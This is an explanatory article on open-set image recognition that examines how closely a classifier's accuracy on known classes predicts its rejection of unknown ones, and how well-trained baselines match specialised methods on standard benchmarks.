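# Closed-set accuracy as a predictor of open-set rejection

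## What do closed-set accuracy and open-set rejection measure?

Open-set recognition (OSR) is the task of naming what an image shows when it belongs to one of the classes in a classifier's training data, and declining to name it when it does not. The training classes are called the known classes, or the closed set. Classes that appear at test time but were absent from training are the unknown classes, or the open set. For example, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, trained networks on 100 of the 200 species in Caltech-UCSD Birds, a standard research collection of bird photographs, and held back the other 100 for testing. An ordinary classifier trained this way has 100 outputs, one per species, so it gives one of those 100 names even to a photograph of a species outside the training set.

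The error can be harmful in medicine. *SmoothOperator* (Bahavan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a diagnostic tool for five skin conditions that assigns a sixth condition to one of the five.

Closed-set accuracy is the share of test images from known classes that a classifier labels correctly, so photographs of unknown species don't affect it. Open-set rejection is the decision that an image belongs to none of the known classes, regardless of which of the 100 names the classifier would otherwise have chosen. Open-set recognition (OSR) requires both. Whether a classifier that does well on the first also does well on the second is an empirical question, and following an image through the network helps show why the answer isn't obvious.

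### From an image to a decision

Most of the network's layers serve to turn the pixels into a list of numbers, often several hundred or a few thousand of them, called the feature vector, $\varphi(x)$. The length of this vector is the feature norm. The final layer holds one set of weights $w_c$ and an offset $b_c$ for each known class, and computes from them a raw number per class, the logit:

$$z_c(x) = w_c \cdot \varphi(x) + b_c$$

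A function called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities:

$$p_c(x) = \frac{e^{z_c(x)}}{\sum_{k} e^{z_k(x)}}$$

The predicted label is the class with the largest logit, and therefore the largest probability. The probabilities over the known classes always add up to one, so none is left for a bird from any other class.

Rejection therefore needs an extra step. Someone picks a score $S(x)$ that tends to be high for known classes, and a threshold $\theta$. van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026), in *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*, write the resulting rule in essentially this form:

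$$\text{output}(x) = \begin{cases} \text{the class with the largest logit} & \text{if } S(x) \ge \theta \\ \text{unknown} & \text{if } S(x) < \theta \end{cases}$$

The oldest score in common use for deep networks is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, put forward:

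$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_c \, p_c(x)$$

Classifiers often give unfamiliar images a high maximum softmax probability (MSP), although the hope behind the method is that they will spread their probability over many classes. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the top probability averaged 91%. Real digits usually scored higher still. When one digit was compared with one noise image, the digit had the higher score about nine times in ten. MSP therefore ranks images fairly well, even though it is a poor measure of confidence.

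The maximum logit score (MLS) skips the softmax:

$$S_{\text{MLS}}(x) = \max_c \, z_c(x)$$

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) proposed the maximum logit score (MLS) under the name MaxLogit in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, and Vaze and colleagues later adopted it for open-set recognition. MLS can separate images that have the same maximum softmax probability (MSP). Suppose a three-class network gives one image the logits 5, 2 and 1, and another the logits 2, −1 and −2. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, which are the same for both images, so both have an MSP of 94%. Their MLS values are 5 and 2. The difference in logit size that softmax discards is useful for rejection, largely because it carries information about the feature norm.

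Neither score changes the predicted label. As van den Bergh and colleagues note, most scoring rules keep the class with the largest logit as the prediction, so a trained network has the same closed-set accuracy under all of them but a separate rejection result for each. The standard baseline is an ordinary classifier with a simple score such as MSP or MLS and no special training for rejection.

### Scoring the rejections

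Suppose three photographs of known bird species get scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two photographs of unknown species get 0.5 and 0.3. A threshold of 0.6 rejects both unknown birds but also rejects a known one. Lowering it to 0.35 keeps all the known birds but accepts one unknown bird. No threshold gets all five right, and which error is worse depends on the application.

Researchers usually avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of known images accepted against the share of unknown images accepted as the threshold moves from high to low. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen known image scores higher than a randomly chosen unknown one, an interpretation Hendrycks and Gimpel also use. The five photographs make 3 × 2 = 6 pairs of one known and one unknown bird. The known birds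 at 0.9 and 0.8 score higher than both unknown birds, while the known bird at 0.4 scores higher than the unknown bird at 0.3 but lower than the one at 0.5. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so an AUROC of 83% does not mean that the system handles 83% of images correctly, and squaring all five scores above would leave it unchanged. It is also the same whether unknown birds make up half of the photographs or one in ten thousand, although a user would notice the difference. Most important here, AUROC ignores whether the classifier names the species correctly. If the classifier had given the wrong species name to the bird that scored 0.8, the AUROC would still be 83%. Chen, Peng and colleagues objected to this in *Adversarial Reciprocal Points Learning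 for Open Set Recognition* (2021) and reported a second measure alongside AUROC.

*Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (Dhamija, Günther and Boult, 2018) introduced that measure, the open-set classification rate (OSCR). At every threshold, it plots the share of known images that the system both accepts and labels correctly against the share of unknown images that it wrongly accepts. Papers commonly report the area under this curve as a single OSCR figure. In the example, with the bird at 0.8 mislabelled, only the birds at 0.9 and 0.4 can add to the area. They score higher than the unknown images in three of the six comparisons, so the area is 50%.

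When the threshold is so low that the system accepts everything, the OSCR curve ends at closed-set accuracy, here two in three. The area under the curve can therefore never exceed the accuracy, so a link between the two is partly built into the metric. AUROC has no such ceiling, because a classifier could in principle mislabel every known bird and still give all of them higher scores than the unknown ones. A link between accuracy and AUROC therefore has to come from how classifiers behave.

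Both areas average over thresholds that nobody would use. Dhamija and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits and tested it with characters from the Devanagari script as unknowns. With the threshold set to accept 10% of the unknown characters, plain softmax scoring accepted and correctly labelled 90% of the digits. With the threshold set to accept 1%, it accepted and correctly labelled only 8% of the digits, a drop that an average over the whole curve would hide.

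To compare accuracy with AUROC across many classifiers, researchers plot each classifier as a point and compute a correlation. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line, from −1 (a perfect falling line) through 0 (no linear trend) to 1 (a perfect rising line). The Spearman correlation applies the same calculation to ranks, so it measures how consistently the more accurate classifiers are also better at rejection, even if the trend is not a straight line. For example, four invented classifiers with accuracies of 60, 70, 80 and 90% and AUROCs of 70, 71, 73 and 95% have a Spearman correlation of 1, because accuracy and AUROC rank them in the same order. Their Pearson correlation is 0.84, because nearly all of the improvement in AUROC comes in the last step. Neither correlation measures how much rejection improves for each extra point of accuracy, and a high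 correlation does not establish that raising accuracy causes the improvement.

### New classes and new-looking images

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, a neighbouring field, has the broader aim of flagging inputs that differ from the training data in any way. It shares many methods with open-set recognition (OSR) and differs mainly in how it tests them. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) describes the usual tests in each field. A typical OSR test divides one dataset by class. With CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles, six classes might serve as known and four as unknown. An OOD test would use a model trained on all ten classes and mix in pictures from elsewhere, such as photographs of house numbers.

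These set-ups involve different kinds of change. Semantic shift is a change in which classes appear, as when a classifier trained on 100 bird species receives a photograph of a 101st, taken with a similar camera in similar light. Covariate shift is a change in how images look while the classes stay the same, as when the classifier receives a pencil drawing of a cardinal, one of its known species. For ImageNet, a photograph collection whose standard version has 1,000 classes, Wang and colleagues represent semantic shift with classes from a larger version of the collection. They represent covariate shift with artistic renditions of known classes and photographs degraded by effects such as blur and noise.

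Researchers disagree about what a system should do with the drawing. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a 2021 survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues, says that most OOD research targets semantic shift, and that in most tasks a good classifier should recognise a known class in an unfamiliar style. On that view, rejecting the drawing is a mistake. The survey allows exceptions such as medical imaging, where a cautious system might rightly refuse anything unlike its training data. Wang and colleagues instead treat covariate shift as the part of the problem that OOD detection should address. There is less disagreement about OSR, since its target is the new class. But when a test changes class and appearance together, as the house numbers do, we can't tell from that test alone which change affected the score.

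### Why accuracy and rejection might have pulled apart

Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013) gave the problem its first formal definition in *Toward Open Set Recognition*. They objected that conventional classifiers divide up the whole space of possible feature vectors, and so label even points far from any training example. In their example, a classifier that separates dogs from frogs and birds labels a raccoon "dog", because the raccoon falls on the dogs' side of the boundary and nothing limits how far that side extends. They defined open space risk as the fraction of the space assigned to a class that lies far from the known data. By their definition, an open-set recogniser minimises the sum of this risk and the ordinary error on the training classes. Adding the two terms makes rejection look like something a method has to supply in addition to good classification.

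In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult (2016) estimated the probability that an input was unknown from activation patterns inside the network, and reported significantly better results than a threshold on softmax probabilities. Later methods generated artificial unknown images for training or modelled the distribution of the known classes, and the reported gap over the softmax threshold widened. In results compiled by Vaze and colleagues for the CIFAR-10 test with six known classes and four unknown, the maximum softmax probability (MSP) baseline had an AUROC of 67.7% and the best specialised method had 95.0%.

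Figures like these were hard to interpret because papers often left out closed-set accuracy. New methods often came with longer training, different networks or new ways of varying the training images, any of which might also have improved classification of the known classes. Without the accuracy, a reader could not tell how much of the gain came from the rejection method. Some papers did report it. *Classification-Reconstruction Learning for Open-Set Recognition* (Yoshihashi, You and colleagues, 2018) showed that its method left accuracy roughly unchanged, which met the usual standard at the time of improving rejection without making classification worse.

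Yoshihashi and colleagues also gave a reason to expect a conflict. Training on labels teaches a network to keep whatever separates the known classes, and other details tend to disappear in the later layers. If bill shape and wing colour are enough to tell 100 species apart, training does not push the network to represent leg colour. A 101st species that differs only in its legs will then have the same representation as a known one, and no scoring rule can separate them. To keep more of the image, Yoshihashi and colleagues trained the network to reconstruct its input as well as classify it. By their reasoning, the harder a classifier is trained on its known classes, the more it should overfit to them, learning features that serve little else, and the worse it should become at rejection.

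Whether closed-set accuracy and open-set rejection trade off or improve together depends on how much the features that separate known classes from each other overlap with those that distinguish a new class. They should trade off if the overlap is small. With a large overlap, a network that learns finer distinctions among 100 species also learns to detect a 101st, so accuracy and rejection should improve together, as Vaze and colleagues reported in 2021.

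## How closely does rejection of unknown classes follow accuracy on known ones?

On the benchmarks that open-set research used in 2021, closed-set accuracy and rejection of unknown classes rose together almost in a straight line. Vaze and colleagues trained one small network in several ways on several image collections and found a Pearson correlation of 0.95 between closed-set accuracy and AUROC for detecting unknown classes. Their larger tests gave correlations from 0.63 to 1.00, and other groups have since made the comparison on hundreds of classifiers and on brain recordings. Most of these tests confirm the link, but the correlation is usually below 0.95.

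### One small network on five datasets

Vaze and colleagues used VGG32, a network also used in earlier open-set papers, which has nine convolutional layers and describes each image with 128 numbers before its final layer. They trained it with three methods. The first was the baseline, scored with the maximum softmax probability (MSP). The second, adversarial reciprocal points learning (ARPL), was developed by Chen, Peng and colleagues. It learns one point per known class that represents everything outside that class. The further an image's features lie from a class's point, the more probable that class is, and the largest of these distances is the score for "known". The third, ARPL+CS, adds artificial "confusing samples" that stand in for unknown classes and trains the network to place them equally far from every point.

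Vaze and colleagues tested three methods on five datasets. For MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers) and CIFAR-10, six of the ten classes were known and four unknown. For CIFAR+50, four CIFAR-10 classes were known and 50 classes from the related CIFAR-100 collection were unknown. TinyImageNet, a set of 200 ImageNet classes, had 20 known classes and 180 unknown ones. Because results depend on which classes are known, they averaged each result over five different splits into known and unknown classes. The correlation of 0.95 measures how close the fifteen points, one for each method on each dataset, lie to a line.

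The 0.95 correlation is hard to interpret because it pools the datasets. Suppose three digit classifiers have accuracies of 97, 98 and 99% and AUROCs of 98, 97 and 96%, and three classifiers of everyday objects have accuracies of 60, 62 and 64% and AUROCs of 62, 61 and 60%. On each dataset, the more accurate classifier is worse at rejection. Yet the correlation across all six is 0.99, because both classification and rejection are easier on digits than on objects. The real datasets also range from very easy to hard, so some of the 0.95 probably reflects differences between datasets rather than between classifiers.

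A fairer test keeps the dataset fixed and changes only the training, as Vaze and colleagues did on TinyImageNet with the same small network. They started with 100 passes through the training data and random cropping. They then added longer training, a smoother learning-rate schedule, stronger image augmentation, label smoothing (training towards slightly softened targets instead of all-or-nothing ones) and finally an ensemble of five networks. With the maximum logit score (MLS), AUROC rose from 69.6% to 84.0% while accuracy rose from 64.3% to 85.3%. The correlation between AUROC and accuracy across these recipes was 0.93, so the link doesn't depend on mixing easy and hard datasets.

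The gain in AUROC per point of accuracy varied a lot. Doubling the training time and changing the schedule added 13.4 points of accuracy and 5.2 points of AUROC. Label smoothing, added late, brought only 1.7 points of accuracy but 4.6 points of AUROC, so some of its benefit to rejection probably didn't come from higher accuracy. Most of the recipes also build on earlier ones, so anything else that increased from recipe to recipe, such as the number of training passes, would correlate with AUROC too.

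Across the five divisions of TinyImageNet into known and unknown classes, the baseline's accuracy varied more than its AUROC, with standard deviations of 4.8 and 1.4 points. On the trend across training recipes, a 4.8-point change in accuracy would go with a change of about three points in AUROC. An easier set of twenty known classes therefore seems to improve rejection less than better training does for the same gain in accuracy. On MNIST, AUROC varied more than accuracy, with standard deviations of 1.3 and 0.2 points.

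Accuracy is also closest to its maximum on MNIST, and Vaze and colleagues note that the trend looks less clear at very high accuracies. They suggest that either AUROC is also very high there, which makes any pattern hard to see, or the relation itself may weaken as accuracy nears its maximum. Fifteen points on five datasets are too few to tell which explanation is right.

### ImageNet networks and the transformer exception

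For a larger test, Vaze and colleagues used pretrained classifiers of the standard 1,000 ImageNet classes from a public library. Three families were convolutional: VGG, ResNet and EfficientNet. The two without convolutions were the vision transformer (ViT), which treats an image as a sequence of patches, and MLP-Mixer. The unknown images came from two sets of 1,000 other ImageNet classes, a Hard set close to the known classes in ImageNet's category tree and an Easy set far from them.

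The correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.88 on the Hard set and 0.63 on the Easy set. A straight-line fit on accuracy therefore accounts for 77% of the variation in AUROC on the Hard set and 40% on the Easy set. Vaze and colleagues found the weaker fit unsurprising because the architectures were so different, and no family was much better at rejection than the others. Among the ResNets alone, the correlation was 0.99 on the Hard set and 1.00 on the Easy set. Vaze and colleagues also tested four ResNets trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the unknown classes, and found a correlation of 0.97.

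| What Vaze and colleagues varied | Unknown classes | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Method and dataset, one small network | Held-out classes, five datasets | 0.95 |
| Training recipe, one small network | 180 TinyImageNet classes | 0.93 |
| Architecture, ImageNet networks | Hard ImageNet classes | 0.88 |
| Architecture, ImageNet networks | Easy ImageNet classes | 0.63 |
| Networks within the ResNet family | Hard ImageNet classes | 0.99 |
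| Networks within the ResNet family | Easy ImageNet classes | 1.00 |
| Four ResNets trained on CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.97 |

The highest correlations in the table come from the fewest networks. The CIFAR-100 correlation of 0.97 is based on four networks, and the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.13 to almost 1, so the link could be weak or nearly perfect. There are also only a handful of ImageNet ResNets. Networks in one family differ mainly in size, and bigger ResNets tend to be more accurate, so rejection may correlate almost as closely with size as with accuracy.

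The vision transformer did not fit the trend on either ImageNet set. Vaze and colleagues point out that it had an advantage because it was pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of the dataset that contains the supposedly unknown classes, before being fine-tuned on the 1,000 known ones. It had already learned to tell some of the "unknown" classes apart, which is a good reason not to count it as a clean counterexample. Pretraining may not be the whole explanation, since MLP-Mixer had the same kind of pretraining and Vaze and colleagues name only the transformer as an exception.

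### 525 ImageNet classifiers

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet*, tested the link on a far larger sample, 525 publicly available ImageNet classifiers. They drew the unknown classes from ImageNet-21k and removed those that overlap with the known classes. For example, they removed "bear" because "brown bear" is a known class, and "pool table" because photographs of pool tables usually contain pool balls, another known class. They kept lookalikes by default. The viceroy butterfly closely resembles the monarch, a known class, and every network in the study labelled more than half of the viceroy photographs as monarchs.

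They also graded difficulty in a new way, separately for each classifier. For every unknown class, they averaged the scores the classifier gave to 150 of its images. A high average means the classifier tends to mistake the class for a known one. They sorted the classes by this average and picked eleven groups of 1,000 neighbouring classes, evenly spaced from level 0, the easiest, to level 10, the hardest. They computed the AUROC at each level on 50 other images per class.

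Each classifier gets its own test, so level 5 for one network may contain different classes from level 5 for another. Galil and colleagues argue that comparisons are still fair at the extremes. Suppose classifier A does better on its own hardest classes than classifier B does on B's hardest classes. A must do at least as well on B's hardest classes as on its own, because its own are by construction the worst possible group for it, so A also beats B on B's hardest classes. The same reasoning applies in reverse at level 0, but it gives no guarantee for the levels in between.

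Accuracy was the best predictor of rejection that the study found. The Spearman correlation between accuracy and AUROC averaged over all levels was 0.65. It was between 0.60 and 0.73 at levels 0 to 8, and weaker at levels 9 and 10. At level 10 nearly all the classifiers are close to guessing, which leaves few real differences for accuracy to predict. The ranking of the networks also changes with the level. The rankings at levels 0 and 10 have a correlation of only 0.38, while those at levels 4 and 5 agree almost perfectly (0.99).

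This seems to conflict with Vaze and colleagues' finding of a tighter link for Hard classes than for Easy ones, but the two studies define difficulty differently. Vaze and colleagues chose their Hard classes by meaning, and a typical ResNet still reached an AUROC of about 73% on them. Level 10 contains whatever a particular network is worst at rejecting, and no network does much better than chance there.

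Among the most accurate 20% of the networks (about 105), the correlation between accuracy and AUROC fell to between 0.34 and 0.43. This drop is weak evidence that the relation changes near the top, because a correlation shrinks whenever the range of the predictor narrows, even if the underlying relation stays the same. If accuracies roughly follow a bell curve and AUROC rises with them in a straight line with even scatter, keeping only the top fifth of networks reduces a correlation of 0.65 to about 0.37, which is close to what was observed. Other work does find a reversal, notably *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), in which detection rises and then falls as accuracy grows.

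Another predictor did become stronger among the best networks. Galil and colleagues measured how well each classifier's confidence separates its correct answers from its mistakes, using an AUROC with mislabelled images of known classes in place of images of unknown ones. Across all 525 networks, this measure's correlation with rejection was between 0.4 and 0.5 at most levels, lower than that of accuracy. Among the top 20%, it rose to between 0.54 and 0.77. Of two networks with the same high accuracy, the one that gives its own mistakes lower confidence is therefore more likely to be better at rejecting unknown classes.

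### The score, the size and the pretraining

Galil and colleagues computed these correlations with the maximum softmax probability (MSP) only. They also tested other scores, which had large and uneven effects on the AUROC. The maximum logit score (MLS) made rejection worse than MSP for most networks, but it improved the vision transformers. The best transformer gained 10.6%, making it the best combination of network and score in the study. ODIN, which rescales the logits and slightly alters the image before scoring it, helped most networks. Its effect also depended on difficulty, with gains for the same transformer of 0.4% at level 0 and 9% at level 10.

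The correlation of 0.65 is specific to the score used, because changing the score changes a network's AUROC but not its accuracy. With MLS, the gap between the transformers and many of the other networks would widen, and the correlation could well be different.

Network size predicted rejection less well than accuracy did. Across all the networks, the Spearman correlation between the number of parameters and AUROC at the middle difficulty level was 0.45. The correlation varied widely between families. It was 0.79 for the ResNets and 0.91 for the vision transformers, but −0.85 for Res2Net, a variant of the ResNet, and −0.94 for Twins, another transformer design. Many families have only a few members, so these figures are rough. Still, given the ResNets' 0.79, size may plausibly explain part of the near-perfect linear relationship that Vaze and colleagues found in that family.

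The large sample also helps explain the transformer exception. Galil and colleagues compared pairs of networks that had the same architecture and training, except that one of each pair was pretrained on ImageNet-21k. Pretraining improved rejection, most clearly at the easier levels. However, their unknown classes also came from ImageNet-21k, so the pretrained networks had the same unfair advantage as the transformer in the earlier study.

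Some transformers outperformed every other kind of network, including at equal size, while other transformers trained on a similar amount of data did not. Galil and colleagues could not identify what the successful ones had in common.

CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, departs even further from a linear relationship between accuracy and rejection. Galil and colleagues used it without training it on the ImageNet classes. They compared each image with the names of the 1,000 known classes and used the highest similarity as the score. The best version had a higher average AUROC than 96% of the other networks, though it fell below the median at level 10. When they added a classification layer trained on the known classes, CLIP's confidence separated its correct answers from its mistakes much better, but its rejection of unknown classes became mediocre. However, CLIP's training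 data is so broad that few ImageNet classes can have been truly unknown to it.

### Cutting the training data

Comparing networks that other people trained for their own purposes leaves many differences uncontrolled. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *ICONIC-444*, ran a small but more controlled test. Their dataset holds 3.1 million photographs of small objects falling through an industrial sorting machine, in 444 classes, most of them foods. For this test they trained a ResNet18, one of the smaller ResNets, to tell apart seven almond-related classes. They then cut the training set in steps, starting from about 9,400 images, and kept the test images the same.

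The measure of rejection was the false positive rate, which is the share of unknown images accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of known images. Lower is better. The rate was averaged over three training runs and 22 post-hoc detectors, which are scoring rules added to an already trained classifier. The unknown images were of four kinds: other foods, non-food objects such as glass and stones from the same machine, ordinary photographs from public datasets, and synthetic images such as noise or plain colour.

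As the training data shrank, accuracy and rejection got worse together. Rejection of other foods and of non-food objects suffered most. Rejection of ordinary photographs and synthetic images worsened noticeably only when the data was cut drastically. An almond classifier's accuracy thus seems to matter more for rejecting objects that resemble almonds than for rejecting those that look nothing like the training images.

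Only the amount of data changed, so differences in architecture or training recipe can't explain the joint decline. This makes the test stronger evidence than a scatter plot of downloaded networks. But it doesn't isolate the effect of accuracy, because a network trained on fewer images also learns poorer features, which could harm classification and rejection separately. Krumpl and colleagues report no correlation coefficient and tested only one task with one architecture.

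Their main benchmark also shows that rejection can vary widely at the same accuracy, depending on the scoring rule. On the same trained networks, AUROC averaged over four classification tasks and two architectures ranged from 44% for the worst detector to 95.5% for the best, GRAM, which detects unusual patterns of activity across the network's layers. MSP reached 81% and MLS 76%.

Krumpl and colleagues also tested pretraining on the almond task, using the convolutional network ConvNeXt-P. Pretraining on ImageNet raised the AUROC of MSP from 57.5% to 93.9% for the ordinary photographs. Krumpl and colleagues attribute part of this gain to the network's familiarity with some of the photographs, which came from ImageNet itself. For the other foods, the AUROC rose from 73.1% to 87.7%. Overlap between the datasets can hardly explain this smaller gain, because the network had not seen the sorting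 machine's pictures before. Pretraining can therefore help rejection both by showing the network the unknown classes in advance and by teaching it more useful features. An ImageNet test that draws its unknowns from ImageNet-21k mixes the two effects.

### Brain signals

The link also appears outside image recognition. In *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs*, Mulder, Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues (2026) studied brain-computer interfaces, which turn brain activity into commands for a device. Scalp electrodes record a person's brain signals while they make or imagine a movement, and a classifier identifies the movement. If the person does something the classifier never learned, the device should do nothing.

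The researchers used three public datasets with four classes each, such as left hand, right hand, feet and tongue. For each person, they trained a small network on three classes and treated the fourth as unknown, repeating this with each class as the unknown. They also trained networks on only two known classes. They measured performance on the known classes by AUROC instead of accuracy, then computed its Spearman correlation with the AUROC for rejection, separately for seven scoring methods.

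Besides the softmax score, the comparison also included Monte Carlo dropout, which averages many passes through the network with some units switched off at random, and an ensemble of five networks. The energy score is a smoothed version of the maximum logit. The nearest-neighbour method measures the distance to the nearest training examples. Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class, and deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ) measures the distance to a learned centre for each class.

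| Scoring method in Mulder and colleagues | BNCI2014 (9 people) | Schirrmeister2017 (12 people) | Stieger2021 (62 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.77 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Energy score | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.76 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| DDU | 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.05 |
| DUQ | 0.19 | 0.05 | none found |

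For five of the seven methods, the correlation was positive and statistically significant on all three datasets. It was strongest on Stieger2021, which has the most people and the most recordings per person. DDU and DUQ showed no significant correlation on any dataset. They were also poor at rejecting unknown classes, with typical AUROCs close to 50%. On Schirrmeister2017 their results varied widely from run to run, but runs with better rejection did not tend to have higher classification accuracy.

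These coefficients measure something different from those for images, because the network and training procedure stayed the same and mostly the person varied. Brain signals are noisy, and some people produce much clearer patterns than others. Clear signals make familiar movements easier to classify and may also make unfamiliar ones easier to notice. Mulder and colleagues suggest that better classifiers will bring better rejection, but a correlation across people doesn't test that directly. A direct test would require training several networks of different quality on the same person's signals.

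Comparing the three datasets also shows that networks can classify known classes well and still reject unknown ones poorly. On Schirrmeister2017, the networks had an average AUROC of 96% on the known classes, the highest of the three, but their median AUROC for rejection with the softmax score was 55%, barely better than guessing. On Stieger2021, they were somewhat worse on the known classes (91%) but better at rejection (67%).

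## How much of the specialised methods' advantage survives a better-trained baseline?

In the figures researchers quoted in 2021, the best specialised methods beat an ordinary classifier by about 14 points of AUROC on average. That lead disappeared when Vaze and colleagues trained the ordinary classifier with a modern recipe and used the maximum logit score (MLS). When they retrained ARPL+CS, one of the two strongest methods, in the same way, it scored 0.03 points below the ordinary classifier. In later comparisons, specialised training has kept a lead of a few points on small datasets but mostly lost it on large ones, unless it also used extra images to stand in for the unknown classes.

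The comparison involved three methods. OSRCI (Neal et al., 2018) generates pictures that look like the training images but belong to none of the known classes, then trains a classifier with an extra output for them. OpenHybrid (Zhang et al., 2020) trains a density model alongside the classifier to estimate how common an image's features are among the known classes, and rejects images whose features are rare. ARPL+CS adds confusing samples to the reciprocal-point method.

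Neal and colleagues also set up the standard suite of small benchmarks, and almost all later papers copied their figures for the ordinary classifier.

### From 57.7% to 83.0% on TinyImageNet

On TinyImageNet, the hardest benchmark in the suite, the copied baseline AUROC was 57.7%. Vaze and colleagues traced it to the OSRCI code, which trained every model for only 30 epochs (passes through the training data). They trained the same kind of network for 100 epochs, with the settings that ARPL's developers used, and reached 68.9% with the same score, the maximum softmax probability (MSP). That was more than ten points above the published figures for OSRCI (58.6%) and OpenMax (57.6%; Bendale and Boult, 2016), though longer training might have helped those methods too.

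They then improved the recipe one step at a time. All figures are percentages, averaged over five divisions into known and unknown classes.

| Training of the ordinary classifier | Score | Accuracy | AUROC | OSCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 epochs (the copied figure) | MSP | not given | 57.7 | not given |
| 100 epochs, stepped learning rate, random cropping | MSP | 64.3 | 68.9 | 51.4 |
| Same network, new score | MLS | 64.3 | 69.6 | 50.7 |
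| 200 epochs, cosine schedule | MLS | 77.7 | 74.8 | 64.3 |
| CutOut augmentation | MLS | 77.6 | 75.4 | 64.7 |
| RandAugment in place of CutOut | MLS | 79.8 | 76.6 | 67.3 |
| 600 epochs, schedule restarted twice | MLS | 82.5 | 78.2 | 70.3 |
| Learning-rate warm-up added | MLS | 82.5 | 78.4 | 70.3 |
| Label smoothing added | MLS | 84.2 | 83.0 | 74.3 |
| Ensemble of five networks | MLS | 85.3 | 84.0 | 76.1 |

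The learning rate sets how far each update moves the network's weights. A cosine schedule lowers it smoothly instead of in sudden drops, and warm-up raises it gradually at the start of training. CutOut blanks out part of each training image, and RandAugment applies randomly chosen distortions. Vaze and colleagues chose the strength of RandAugment and label smoothing by accuracy on held-out images of known classes, so no unknown class influenced the choice. They left the ensemble out of their comparison with other methods because the other methods used single networks.

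The total gain over the copied figure is 25.3 points without the ensemble. Training for 100 epochs instead of 30 accounts for 11.2 of those points, nearly half. Changing the score on the 100-epoch network raised AUROC by 0.7 points but lowered OSCR, which also counts correct labels, by the same amount.

ARPL+CS had an advantage under short training. Its developers reported 78.2% on TinyImageNet, 9.3 points above the ordinary classifier with their settings. The full recipe raised ARPL+CS to 82.5% and the ordinary classifier to 83.0%. Plausibly, the learned points and confusing samples provided some of the same benefit that an ordinary classifier gets from longer training and stronger augmentation.

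### The six standard benchmarks

Vaze and colleagues applied the recipe to the other datasets in the suite, tuning it separately for each. In the table, "published" figures come from earlier papers, and "retrained" figures come from Vaze and colleagues' own runs.

| Method (AUROC, %) | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR+10 | CIFAR+50 | TinyImageNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, MSP, published | 97.8 | 88.6 | 67.7 | 81.6 | 80.5 | 57.7 | 79.0 |
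| Ordinary classifier, MSP, retrained | 98.6 | 96.0 | 90.1 | 95.6 | 94.0 | 82.7 | 92.8 |
| Ordinary classifier, MLS, retrained | 99.3 | 97.1 | 93.6 | 97.9 | 96.5 | 83.0 | 94.6 |
| OSRCI, published | 98.8 | 91.0 | 69.9 | 83.8 | 82.7 | 58.6 | 80.8 |
| OSRCI, retrained | 98.5 | 89.9 | 87.2 | 91.1 | 90.3 | 62.6 | 86.6 |
| OpenHybrid, published | 99.5 | 94.7 | 95.0 | 96.2 | 95.5 | 79.3 | 93.4 |
| ARPL+CS, published | 99.7 | 96.7 | 91.0 | 97.1 | 95.1 | 78.2 | 93.0 |
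| ARPL+CS, retrained | 99.2 | 96.8 | 93.9 | 98.1 | 96.7 | 82.5 | 94.5 |

The retrained classifier with MLS averages 15.6 points above the old baseline figures and 0.7 points above the previous state of the art, taking the best earlier figure on each dataset. Better training accounts for 13.9 of the 15.6 points, and switching the score from MSP to MLS accounts for the other 1.7. Without that switch, the retrained classifier would still be slightly below the published averages of OpenHybrid and ARPL+CS.

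Scoring with logits was not entirely new to open-set recognition. Sun and Dong (2023), in *A Survey on Open-Set Image Recognition*, credit Dai and colleagues with observing earlier that logits work better than softmax probabilities.

Retraining raised ARPL+CS by 1.6 points on average, which left it almost exactly level with the ordinary classifier. The two differ by at most half a point on any dataset. ARPL+CS also took 7.5 hours per class split to train on TinyImageNet, compared with 2.5 hours for the ordinary classifier.

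On average, OSRCI went from 1.8 points ahead of the ordinary classifier in the published figures to eight points behind under the new recipe, even though the recipe improved it by 17.3 points on CIFAR-10. On TinyImageNet it reached only 62.6%, less than an ordinary classifier reaches after 100 epochs. Only its last stage, the classifier with the extra output, was retrained, and the image generator was unchanged. A better generator might have narrowed the gap.

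OpenHybrid is the main exception, with a published 95.0% on CIFAR-10 against 93.6% for MLS. CGDL, a generative method built on a different network, had reported 95.3%. When Vaze and colleagues trained OpenHybrid in their own setting, it fell well short of its published results. They suspect this was because they used 600 epochs and batches of 128 images, whereas OpenHybrid's developers used 10,000 epochs and batches of 1,024. The CIFAR-10 lead could therefore come from the density model, the much longer training or both. Training an ordinary classifier for 10,000 epochs would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

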